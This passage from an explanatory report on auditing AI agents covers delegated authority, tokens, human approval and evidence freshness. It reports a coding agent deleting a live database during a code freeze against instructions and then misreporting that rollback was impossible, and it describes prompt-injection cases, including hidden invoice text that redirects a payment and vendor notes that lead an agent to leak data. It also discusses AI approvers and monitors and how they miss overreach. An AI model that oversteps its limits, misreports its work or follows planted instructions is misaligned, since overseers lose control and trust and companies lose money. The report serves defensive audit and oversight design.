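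Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential, which ties the identifier to a secret cryptographic key. The agent uses the key to prove the identifier is its own. Kasselman and colleagues say that credentials must have an expiry time and should be short-lived, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. They advise against static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. Anyone who holds such a key can use it, and its use does not identify them. They also say that the language model itself must not have access to the credentials, because text it reads might trick it into disclosing them.

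Osei then grants the agent access through OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard behind the screens where you choose whether an app may see your calendar. The agent sends Osei to the authorization server, where she signs in and approves the access. The server returns a code to the agent. The agent sends the code back with proof of its own identity and receives an access token, which it presents to the payment service. Osei never has to give the agent her password.

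A typical token contains fields like these:

| Field | Content in the example | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Osei's identifier | Shows on whose behalf the agent acted |
| client_id | The agent's identifier | Shows which agent received the token |
| aud | The payment service | Shows where the token was meant to work |
| scope | Create payments | Shows the kind of action, though often not the recipient or the amount |
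| exp | 10:15 on 4 March | Shows when the token expires, but not whether somebody withdrew the grant earlier |

Work often passes through several services, and the access token may not be enough to trace it. The draft uses OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange for these handovers. This 2020 standard defines a further field called "act", for actor. A token with Osei in "sub" and the agent in "act" shows that the agent was acting for Osei. If the agent passes the job to a second agent, the second agent's identifier can go in "act", with the first agent's nested inside it, so an auditor can see the order of the handovers. The field identifies the parties for the fifth condition but does not show the limits on each one's power.

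Some tokens do not identify a person. For example, an agent that pays invoices overnight can obtain a token on its own behalf, and the auditor then has to look elsewhere for evidence of a human decision. P-7 excluded grants of this kind, but another company could reasonably allow them for small, regular bills.

An access token usually works for many transactions, so someone who steals one from a crash report may be able to use it for a larger payment. In a payment system made of several services, one service can therefore exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token, which contains a unique transaction identifier and details such as the amount. The transaction token does not work for another transaction or a different amount. For an auditor, it is much better evidence about the £48,000 than an access token that permits payments in general.

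Tokens can remain usable after a grant has ended because many services check a token's signature and expiry time without calling the authorization server. Suppose the agent receives a token at 10:00 that lasts an hour, the manager revokes the grant at 10:20 and the agent pays at 10:40. Unless the service has received notice of the revocation, it may accept the payment even though the agent no longer has authority to make it. Kasselman and colleagues require services to stop relying on a revoked token once they receive notice, and services can also ask the authorization server whether a token is still active. An auditor should compare the time of payment with the authorization server's record of revocations, not just with the token's expiry time.

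A smaller problem is that logs written to good security standards may not show what a token permitted. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services log only a token's identifier or hash, because a thief could reuse a whole token. The auditor can then learn what the token permitted only if the authorization server has kept a copy of its contents.

The draft also does not cover the company's own rules. Its scope excludes the format of the policy and how a request such as "pay this invoice" is translated into specific permissions. A company could follow every one of the draft's requirements and still give its agent a limit that no manager had the authority to set.

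### Why a borrowed login destroys the evidence

Setting all this up takes time, and it is tempting to give the agent Osei's username and password. The payment works just as well.

But the records now contain only Osei's identity. If the payment service, the bank portal and the company's network log all show her account at 10:40, three independent records agree, but the auditor still cannot tell who acted. Osei may have made the payment herself or asked the agent to make it. The agent may also have made it without being asked, or at the request of a colleague with access to the agent. Zhao's fourth email was similarly undecidable because a person may have shared the agent's account.

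The second condition therefore becomes very hard to test. Osei's authority may cover £48,000, but the auditor cannot show whether the payment relied on that authority directly or on a grant to the agent. If something goes wrong, Osei can blame the agent, and the agent's operator can blame her. Disabling the agent's account to stop it would also lock her out.

To avoid this, the company has to give the agent its own identity. A single API key shared by five agents causes much the same trouble, even though no human password is involved.

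### The case for authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that an outside service dealing with an agent should also be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person and that it has permission for the action in question.

South and colleagues first argue that the alternatives are weak. A user can write limits into the agent's instructions, but the model may misread them or an attacker may override them. An operator can block certain tools or websites, but this control is coarse and gives no information to the service the agent connects to. They give the example of a doctor who uses a text-only agent to log in to a patient portal. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and shows it a video assessment, which it cannot process. The agent adds a standard caveat to its diagnosis, and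 everybody overlooks the caveat.

One proposal uses three linked tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two, for instance by hash. The delegation token should set conditions on its validity, such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether it has been revoked, and it can state the agent's goal and limits. A bank that received all three tokens could check the delegation before moving the money, and both the bank and the company could keep the evidence.

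Writing the limits down is harder. South and colleagues distinguish between limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", and limits on resources, such as particular folders or databases. Resources are easier to list, and ordinary software can enforce the list reliably, so they recommend formal permissions over resources as the foundation. A language model can translate a user's plain request into those permissions, which the user then reviews. South and colleagues do not consider natural language reliable enough to enforce a policy by itself.

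This design is persuasive, but South and colleagues leave testing of the translation step to later work. If a user asks for access to everything about "projectAlpha" except the financial folders, she relies on the model to find every financial folder and on her own review to catch any it missed. Her review is a form of human approval, and how much it proves is an open question.

A bigger gap for a company is that a delegation token can prove that Osei granted a power without proving that she had it. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this with a protocol that checks an agent against the same versioned record of organisational authority that governs human delegates. If Osei may approve only £20,000, a £50,000 payment should be refused even if she signed the grant for it. Because the record is versioned, an auditor can also reconstruct the limits that applied on the day.

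The payments industry is working on a narrower version of the same idea. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate, tied by a hash to the transaction's contents. Other researchers have proposed that each mandate work only once. Without that rule, an agent might use a genuine approval for one £48,000 payment to make it twice.

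### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable".

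The deletion worked, so the agent had technical access, but it did not have authority. Lemkin could delete his own data and had given the agent power to work on the application, which satisfies the first two conditions. However, his instruction to show changes first limited that power, and the freeze suspended the agent's power to make any changes. The deletion therefore fails the third and fourth conditions.

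An auditor might have had trouble proving this from an access log. Lemkin gave the agent written instructions, and nothing in the reports suggests that the system controlling the database received them, so that system's log could have shown a valid login and a permitted command. The instructions were the best evidence of the limits of the agent's authority, and an auditor would have needed a copy that the agent could not change.

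The agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked", but that statement is not evidence of what caused the deletion. According to Fortune (2025), it also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, nonetheless describes the loss as permanent. An auditor should check the database itself rather than rely on the agent's account or the OECD entry.

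Replit's response supports South and colleagues' preference for limits on resources. The company automatically separated development and production databases, improved rollback and added a planning-only mode. With the databases separate, an agent that ignores a freeze should be unable to reach the live data.

### When the user consents and the platform does not

Lemkin's case involved one principal and his own data. A shopping agent also needs somebody else's website, whose owner may object.

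Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and sued in November 2025 under a federal computer-hacking law and its Californian counterpart. In March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding strong evidence that the assistant accessed users' Amazon accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's.

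The appeals court disagreed in August, when three Ninth Circuit judges held in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, as the hacking law uses the word. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law might expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

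The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the Ninth Circuit's decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

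Amazon then turned to contract law. It blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents breach the conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that soon afterwards, on 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a federal judge in California dismissed part of the suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

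The first condition is the difficult one. A customer can let an agent spend her money, but she may not have the power to let it use Amazon's shop if she has agreed to terms that exclude agents. The August ruling does not settle whether she does. An order may comply with all of a company's internal limits and still breach its contract with the platform, so a company whose purchasing agent orders supplies online should keep the platform's terms, as they stood when the order was placed, with its record of the authority it gave the agent.

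The dispute also shows a weakness in the case for authenticated delegation. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string, text that would have let Amazon see that an AI agent was active. Amazon could have used it to block the assistant. South and colleagues want agents to identify themselves so that services can trust them, but services can use the same information to block them. As long as blocking is likely, some vendors will have a reason to keep their agents anonymous, and auditors will lose the evidence that identification provides.

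### Actions that pass every technical check

An agent can hold a valid token and still act on the wrong person's wishes. Suppose a fraudster has added a line to the £48,000 invoice, in white text that Osei can't see, stating that the supplier has a new bank account. The model reads the line and calls the payment tool with the fraudster's account number. The token is genuine, and the amount is within the limit.

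Whether the payment was authorised depends on the wording of the grant. If the grant allows payments only to the accounts in the supplier file, this payment fails the third condition. If it allows any payment of up to £50,000, the payment may satisfy all five, much as an employee deceived by a forged letter may have had authority to pay. The finding should then be that the agent relied on false information under a grant that was too wide. If Osei had never asked for a payment and the hidden text had prompted one, a grant that covered only requests from the finance team would not cover it, because an invoice is not a link in the delegation chain.

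Formal limits are useful because they work even when the model has been fooled. A transaction token gives less protection because it only prevents later changes to the details. If the agent was misled before the system issued the token, the token will contain the wrong details.

Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. An agent with a £50,000 limit per payment might settle a £96,000 invoice in two payments of £48,000. Or an agent might have permission to read employees' bank details for expenses and to email suppliers, but not to email those details to a supplier.

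*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one response, a system called Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of the session, along with scopes and budgets, and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. To do the same across several agents, a company would have to keep a shared history up to date. Suppose two agents share a daily limit of £100,000 and have already spent £50,000. If both check the balance at the same time before making a £48,000 payment each, each will calculate a total of £98,000 and go ahead, bringing the real total to £146,000. The protocol in *Provable Authority* avoids this by reserving part of the limit for one payment before another can claim it.

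An auditor needs to know whether anybody wrote the combined limit down. If the grant forbids splitting invoices, the second payment fails the third condition. If no rule mentions splitting, both payments may be authorised, and the fault lies in the rules. Checking a combined limit also takes more evidence than checking a single payment, because the auditor needs a complete record of every other payment that counts towards the limit.

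Finally, an agent may do something unwise with valid authority. For example, it might pay the £48,000 on the day the invoice arrives, although the supplier allows 60 days, and leave the company paying overdraft interest as a result. If the money was the company's, the grant covered the payment and every link in the chain of authority was valid, the auditor should find that the payment was authorised, even if the finance director objects to it.

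The company could add a rule against paying more than five days before the due date, and any earlier payment would then fail the third condition. But it probably bought the agent so that staff would not have to make all these choices, and each new rule leaves the agent less discretion. A human agent who used that discretion carelessly might have breached a duty to the company, but software owes no duties, so the complaint has to go to whoever let it decide when to pay.

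## What a human approval proves

Many companies try to keep control of an agent by having a person approve its important actions. In the payment example, the agent would prepare the £48,000 payment and show Osei an "Approve" button, and the log would record that she approved it. That entry could mean any of four things.

### Four meanings of "approved"

| What "approved" may mean | Records that can show it | What they leave open |
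|---|---|---|
| Somebody clicked a button in the agent's interface | The agent's own log | Whether the entry is accurate, and whether the person at Osei's account was Osei |
| Osei approved a grant | The authorization server's log | Whether she read what she approved |
| Osei made an informed judgement | None directly; notes she wrote and documents she opened are indirect evidence | What she understood |
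| Osei accepted responsibility | A signed statement, or a policy under which approvers answer for payments | Who is responsible in law |

Kasselman and colleagues state in their draft that an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorisation. The confirmation must be tied to a grant from the authorization server, which could send an approval request to Osei's phone. Email tx-23 violated policy P-7 because it had only a confirmation in the agent's interface. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the protocol they suggest for these requests fits poorly when an agent needs an answer in the middle of a task.

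Zhao points out that neither granting permission nor clicking to approve shows what the person understood. Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand a system's limitations, and a log of their confirmations is not evidence that they do.

### When the payee changes after the click

Suppose Osei's screen shows a payment of £48,000 to a supplier's account ending 4417. She approves it at 10:02, and the harness logs "payment approved". The agent then rereads the invoice, follows the line the fraudster hid in it, and calls the payment tool with an account ending 9082. An auditor who matches the approval to the payment by time and amount will find nothing wrong.

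If the approval record had included the payee, account, amount and invoice, the auditor could have seen the mismatch, and the payment service could have refused the payment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking these details from the call that will run, rather than from the agent's description of it, and checking again if they change after review.

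Even exact details may not reveal what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about AI agents and files. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

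Hossain and colleagues give an example closer to accounting. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The approval box then shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, so the approver has no reason to object.

### What approvers catch

Hossain and colleagues tested how much extra information improves people's approval decisions. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of these unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when the screen added the exact details, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth screen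 used the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect of the steps, and people approved 24.2%. The improvement from the third screen to the fourth could be due to chance. Approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% with the first screen to 85.8% with the fourth.

A better screen therefore seems worth having, though people still let through about a quarter of the unsafe actions. One likely reason is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The size of this effect varies widely. In an older experiment summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Even among very experienced readers, the wrong suggestions cut correct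 ratings from 82.3% to 45.5%. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in only about 7% of 560 assessments. An auditor can't safely apply a rate from one kind of work to another.

Approval fatigue is a separate problem, in which people stop paying attention because they get so many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest experiment on it. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

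Anthropic used these results to promote its own automatic approver. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own systems, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

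Asking approvers whether they are sure doesn't help much in judging whether the work is correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a new display of an agent's work with 12 people. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with the display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

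### Tests an auditor can run

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose measuring oversight quality by how approvers behave. An auditor could use three of their measures.

The refusal rate is the easiest measure to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. If 1% of an agent's proposals are bad, a perfect approver refuses only those, but a careless one could have the same refusal rate by refusing 1% at random. Changes in the rate are more useful than its level. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people disagree with the agent less often as time passes or as the work gets more complex, since a decline may mean they are giving in.

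An approver who agrees with an AI's mistake might have made the same mistake without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists matched a wrong AI output in 93 readings. In 81 of those they had already been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 they changed from a right answer to a wrong one, so counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it. A company can tell the two cases apart by having approvers record their own view first. Osei could enter the amount and account she expects before she sees the agent's proposal.

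Time per approval is good for exposing the worst cases, such as 300 payment requests approved in a minute, which is too fast for anyone to have read them. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. However, a good screen can save time without making the review worse. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 38.6 seconds with the full log and 33.2 seconds with the screen that stated the combined effect. Recorded time also includes any breaks the reviewer takes while a request is open.

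Counting clicks and keystrokes is no better, because people who caught the hidden defects spent a larger share of their time not typing. If a company sets a minimum review time, its staff may learn to wait before they click. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this effect, known as Goodhart's law, and add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

The most direct test is a seeded error, in which the auditor plants a bad proposal, such as an invoice with a changed bank account, and sees whether the approver refuses it. The payment must be unable to go through even if the approver accepts it. In its study, for instance, Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt. The test should also include some harmless proposals, because otherwise someone who refused everything would get a perfect score.

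Seeded errors can overstate how well an approver catches mistakes if they are too obvious or if she has just been warned. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an auditor who reveals one planted error should wait before planting the next. Small tests are also imprecise. An approver who catches 18 of 20 seeded errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

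All three tests give only general assurance about an approver. For the £48,000 payment, Osei's notes on the invoice would be better evidence of what she considered.

### Every action, a batch or only the exceptions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving permission. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass.

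| Who decides | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| An AI screens actions and the person decides the exceptions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst partly because most of them only required the agent to ask. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four broad categories, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. They reported feeling in control under all three designs. The difference between rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between rules and AI screening did not.

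Approving every action looks best here, but making 18 decisions in a couple of minutes is unlikely to tire anyone. An accounts-payable clerk might face hundreds a day, and Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session.

Exception-only approval reduces the number of actions a person must review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version in which fixed rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. This approach depends on sorting the actions correctly. The AI in Yan's study passed all seven overreaching actions to a person, but a filter that mistook a fraudulent invoice for a routine one would never show it to Osei.

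Zhao prefers that a person approve a limited batch through the authorization server. Osei might approve Friday's 40 invoices in a single list that gives the supplier, account and amount for each. An auditor could then check every payment against the list. Yan's results don't count against batch approval, because those rules covered whole categories of future actions, while a batch lists known ones. But Osei could easily miss a false invoice among 39 good ones, and Zhao does not test whether people read a list of 40 more carefully than 40 separate prompts.

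### One proposes, another authorises

Banks have long required one person to propose a transaction and another to authorise it, so a thief needs an accomplice and an honest mistake has to get past two people. Khuperkar's *Governing agentic intelligence in regulated financial environments* applies this rule to AI. The agent proposes an action, and a named human approves or adjusts it before it reaches a customer or the bank's records. Khuperkar runs a company that sells AI systems, but auditors already know the principle.

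If Osei asks the agent to pay an invoice and then approves its proposal, the log shows the agent as proposer and Osei as approver, even though Osei both started and authorised the payment. The company should treat whoever instructed the agent as the proposer and have a colleague approve the payment. Mitchell and colleagues add that the approver should not be someone who benefits from the result.

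Volume is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent proposes 3,000 payments a day. At 33 seconds each, the median for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, checking them would take nearly 28 hours, or a full working day for about four people. Even the rested volunteers in that study approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. At this volume, a person's approval of every payment would probably prove little, but a company could still apply the rule properly to new suppliers, changed bank accounts and large amounts.

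Anthropic's automatic approver, a second AI that can approve actions in place of a person, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where people refused 13.6%, and it did no worse in long sessions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version did less well on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. An overseer checking authority must also judge whether the user consented.

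The AI approver sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve a bad action. This gives it some of the independence that the banking rule requires. It also doesn't see the results of the agent's tool calls, so it can't always tell where a detail came from. A payment approver built the same way could not tell whether an account number came from the supplier file or from hidden white text on an invoice. An AI approver cannot accept responsibility, so somebody at the company has to answer for the rules it applies.

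### The dispute over human approval

Khuperkar sees human approval as a real control because it gives a named person the authority to stop an action. Some evidence supports this. In Yan's experiment, participants who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, and Claude Code's users reject plans quite often. People can evidently refuse an agent when they have something specific to judge and haven't already answered a long series of prompts.

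Mitchell and colleagues reply that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill the job requires. They also describe a feedback loop in which agents trained on people's approvals may learn to write proposals that tired people accept. They argue from existing research, some of it on other uses of AI such as essay writing, so the long-term loss of skill among people who approve agents' actions is still more of a concern than a finding. They would keep human oversight, but recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice at doing the work without AI.

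Both sides, including Khuperkar, want people at the points that need judgement rather than at every step. They differ mainly on whether those people can be relied on. The evidence so far favours the sceptics where people approve long runs of routine prompts. The case for human approval is stronger for a few important decisions, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An auditor can test which situation applies at a particular company. A company that counts approval as a control over thousands of payments should be able to produce the results of seeded-error tests.

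## When the information behind an action is current

An approver who reads every detail on the screen can still approve a payment to the wrong account if the details changed after the agent collected them. Auditors therefore have to test the supporting evidence separately from the agent's authority. A piece of evidence was current for an action if it met four conditions:

1. The agent obtained it before acting.
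2. It was no older at that moment than the policy allows.
3. It came from the source that the policy requires.
4. That source had not replaced it by the time the agent acted.

The verdicts work as they do for authority, so if a log records the result of a check but not its time, it can be undecidable whether the information was current when the agent acted.

### Two checks behind the £48,000 payment

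Suppose the agent reads the supplier's bank details in the supplier file at 09:00. At 09:20 the supplier changes its account through an online portal, which updates the file at once. At 10:05 the agent pays the old account.

The company also requires a sanctions check in the 24 hours before any payment. This is a search of government lists of people and firms that the company may not pay. The agent relied on a check from 08:05 the previous day, 26 hours earlier.

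| Condition | Bank details | Sanctions check |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained before the action | Met: 09:00 | Met: 08:05 the day before |
| No older than policy allows | Met: 65 minutes old, under a limit of one day | Failed: 26 hours old, under a limit of 24 |
| From the required source | Met: the supplier file | Met: the official lists |
| Not replaced by the time of the action | Failed: the file changed at 09:20 | Met: the lists had not changed |

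The bank details were recent but wrong. The sanctions check was older than the company's limit allowed, although a new one would have given the same answer. An auditor who looked only at whether the payment caused harm would miss the second failure. It is still worth reporting because the agent could not have known that the lists were unchanged without looking again, which is why the company set the limit.

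*Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol for collecting compliance evidence while software runs, expresses the age limit as a formula:

time of reliance − time of observation ≤ maximum age

The maximum age of evidence depends on factors such as its source, its type and the risk. An event such as notice of a new bank account can make evidence unusable before it reaches that age. If a source is unavailable, the system must follow a rule approved in advance, such as holding the payment, and may not silently treat the last result as current.

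Strong evidence can also be out of date. *EA-Graph* (2026), a design for the memory of coding agents, grades the strength of each fact separately from its freshness. When the source of a proven fact changes, the fact becomes stale and the system does not use it to answer. By the same reasoning, a signed letter from the supplier's bank is strong evidence of the account number on the day it is signed, but weaker a year later.

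The third condition matters because false or outdated evidence can look right. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested this in computer networking by replaying earlier successful runs with evidence that came from the wrong router, had been substituted, or predated a fault. A check of content alone accepted all 27 cases. Fixed rules about origin and freshness rejected all 27, and adding an AI verifier made no difference. The cases were few and artificial, but they suggest that an auditor should check a document's source and time before checking its contents.

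### The gap between checking and acting

Security engineers call the problem with the bank details a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A program checks a fact, then acts on it after it has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of such gaps in AI agents. It examined 66 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel and office systems. In 56 of them, a later step assumed that something read in an earlier step had not changed.

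That figure counts opportunities for failure rather than actual failures. An attacker can exploit such a gap, and a colleague who edits a file at the wrong moment can cause the same error. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work found the problem common and exploitable across ten open-source browser agents.

One remedy is to join the check and the action in a single tool. In Lilienthal and Hong's test, this cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. It would do little for a payment that spends most of its 65 minutes waiting for Osei's approval, so the system should read the supplier file again after she approves and stop the payment if the account has changed.

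Reminding an agent to check again may not be enough. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on booking clinic appointments whose location changed after the agent had seen it. The agent could reopen the original page at any time. It succeeded in none of 16 tasks without help, in 2 of 16 when the confirmation screen included a reminder and a link, and in 15 of 16 when the screen showed the new location.

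The same model approved all ten insurance claims correctly without help when a policy limit changed midway. Claude Sonnet 5 approved only one of ten correctly without help, and nine of ten when it was shown the current policy again. That gain was not statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the study. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that rechecks one kind of fact will recheck another.

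Kadu and colleagues also separate three events that an auditor might confuse: the application serving a page, the harness delivering its contents to the model, and the model understanding them. Records can establish the first two. If the new account number reached the harness but not the model, the fault lies in the software between them, and the agent did not ignore the number.

Agents that keep notes from earlier work can also act on outdated ones. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short memories, each linked to the record behind it, and let them check the records for two. One memory prohibited a type of discount, but in some cases a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. In the main run, agents that saw the prohibition chose to check its source only 20.1% of the time. Where the newer record existed, 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated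 memory.

The links worked throughout. When the experimenter used one of the two checks to open the right record, the number of decisions that agreed with the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The experimenter knew which memory mattered, so the result shows how much a better choice of checks could help, but not how to make that choice. The simpler remedy of adding the date of the latest source record to each memory did not materially change what agents checked. For an auditor, a working link in an agent's notes is evidence of where a fact came from, but the agent may never have opened it.

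The company must also decide when to check. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compares checking permissions at the start of a job, at each access to data and before the system delivers a result, and calls the choice a governance decision. The company faces the same choice with supporting evidence. A check at the start is simple but misses later changes, while repeated checks may interrupt a job halfway through. For a payment, the last check has to come before the money leaves the account.

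### When a fact was true and when the company learned it

An auditor who arrives a month later knows that the £48,000 went to the wrong account, and may conclude from hindsight that the agent should have known as well. To prevent this, the records need to show both when each new fact became true and when the company recorded it. Database designers call these valid time and transaction time.

Suppose the supplier's new account replaces the old one at 09:20 in each of these cases, and the company's policy names the supplier file as the required source.

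| How the news reached the company | When the supplier file changed | Verdict on the bank details used at 10:05 |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier used the portal | 09:20 | Not current: the file had held the new account for 45 minutes |
| The supplier sent an email at 09:20, and a clerk updated the file after lunch | 13:30 | Current under the policy, with a separate finding about the slow update |
| The supplier wrote the next day | 11:00 the next day | Current: the company had not yet received the news |

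The money goes to the wrong account in all three cases. A month later, the supplier file may show only the new account and "effective 09:20". An auditor who had only this record would blame the agent each time, although the agent was at fault in only one case. The file needs to keep the old account number and the time of each edit, as well as the effective time.

The second case is debatable, because somebody in the company could have read the email before 10:05. The company can address this with a policy that requires staff to suspend payments to a supplier as soon as a notice of new bank details arrives. The auditor would then also need the email's arrival time, which could be obtained from the mail system.

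Tallam proposes that an auditor should be able to reach a conclusion about permissions without querying the live system. That is a good rule for evidence too. The company could keep a copy of each supplier record that an agent uses, or a version number that leads to a preserved copy. If it keeps only a link to the live file, the auditor will see today's version, which may differ from the one the agent used.

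### Whether the agent is still the one the company approved

The assessment behind an agent's approval is also evidence, with a date and a scope. Like a bank account number, it can go out of date even if nobody has withdrawn the approval.

Zhao gives a rule for checking the claim that "the deployed agent is the one we documented". The record of a run must identify the model, the versions of its tool descriptions and the version of each control, such as the approval step, and these must match the versions in force. To show that somebody had assessed this combination, an auditor must also compare the record with the versions named in the assessment.

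Suppose the company tested an agent whose payment tool accepted only a supplier's reference number, and a later update lets the tool accept any account number. The old test results are now poor evidence about the agent, even though the model is the same. Documentation that covers only the model would not reveal the change. The auditor also needs the payments policy that was in force when the agent acted.

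How people use the agent is harder to check than its version numbers. Erpenbach (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, argues that a system can keep its approval, its documents and its place on the risk register while its practical role changes. A tool introduced to support decisions can end up making them when people defer to it and sign off as a formality. A tool adopted to summarise documents can end up ranking them, which may carry different legal risks.

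The accounts-payable agent's role could change in the same way. Perhaps the company approved it to propose payments that a clerk would check against the purchase order. A year later, the clerk accepts every proposal, and the warehouse has started to treat a payment as proof that the goods arrived. All the version numbers still match, but the paperwork describes the agent's old role.

Erpenbach recommends a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still influences the same decision, carries the same risk and is subject to the same duty as when the company approved it. The company may also need to reconsider its approval after a material model update, a change of provider or a new connection to another workflow.

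This argument relies on plausible examples and has no data on how often roles drift. "Role" is also vague enough that two reviewers could disagree about what it means. The company can reduce the disagreement by recording at approval what the agent decides, who can overrule it and which other teams use its output. The company also has to define a material update in advance, because reopening the approval for every small change would risk approval fatigue.

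### Whether an agent's reasons show what it relied on

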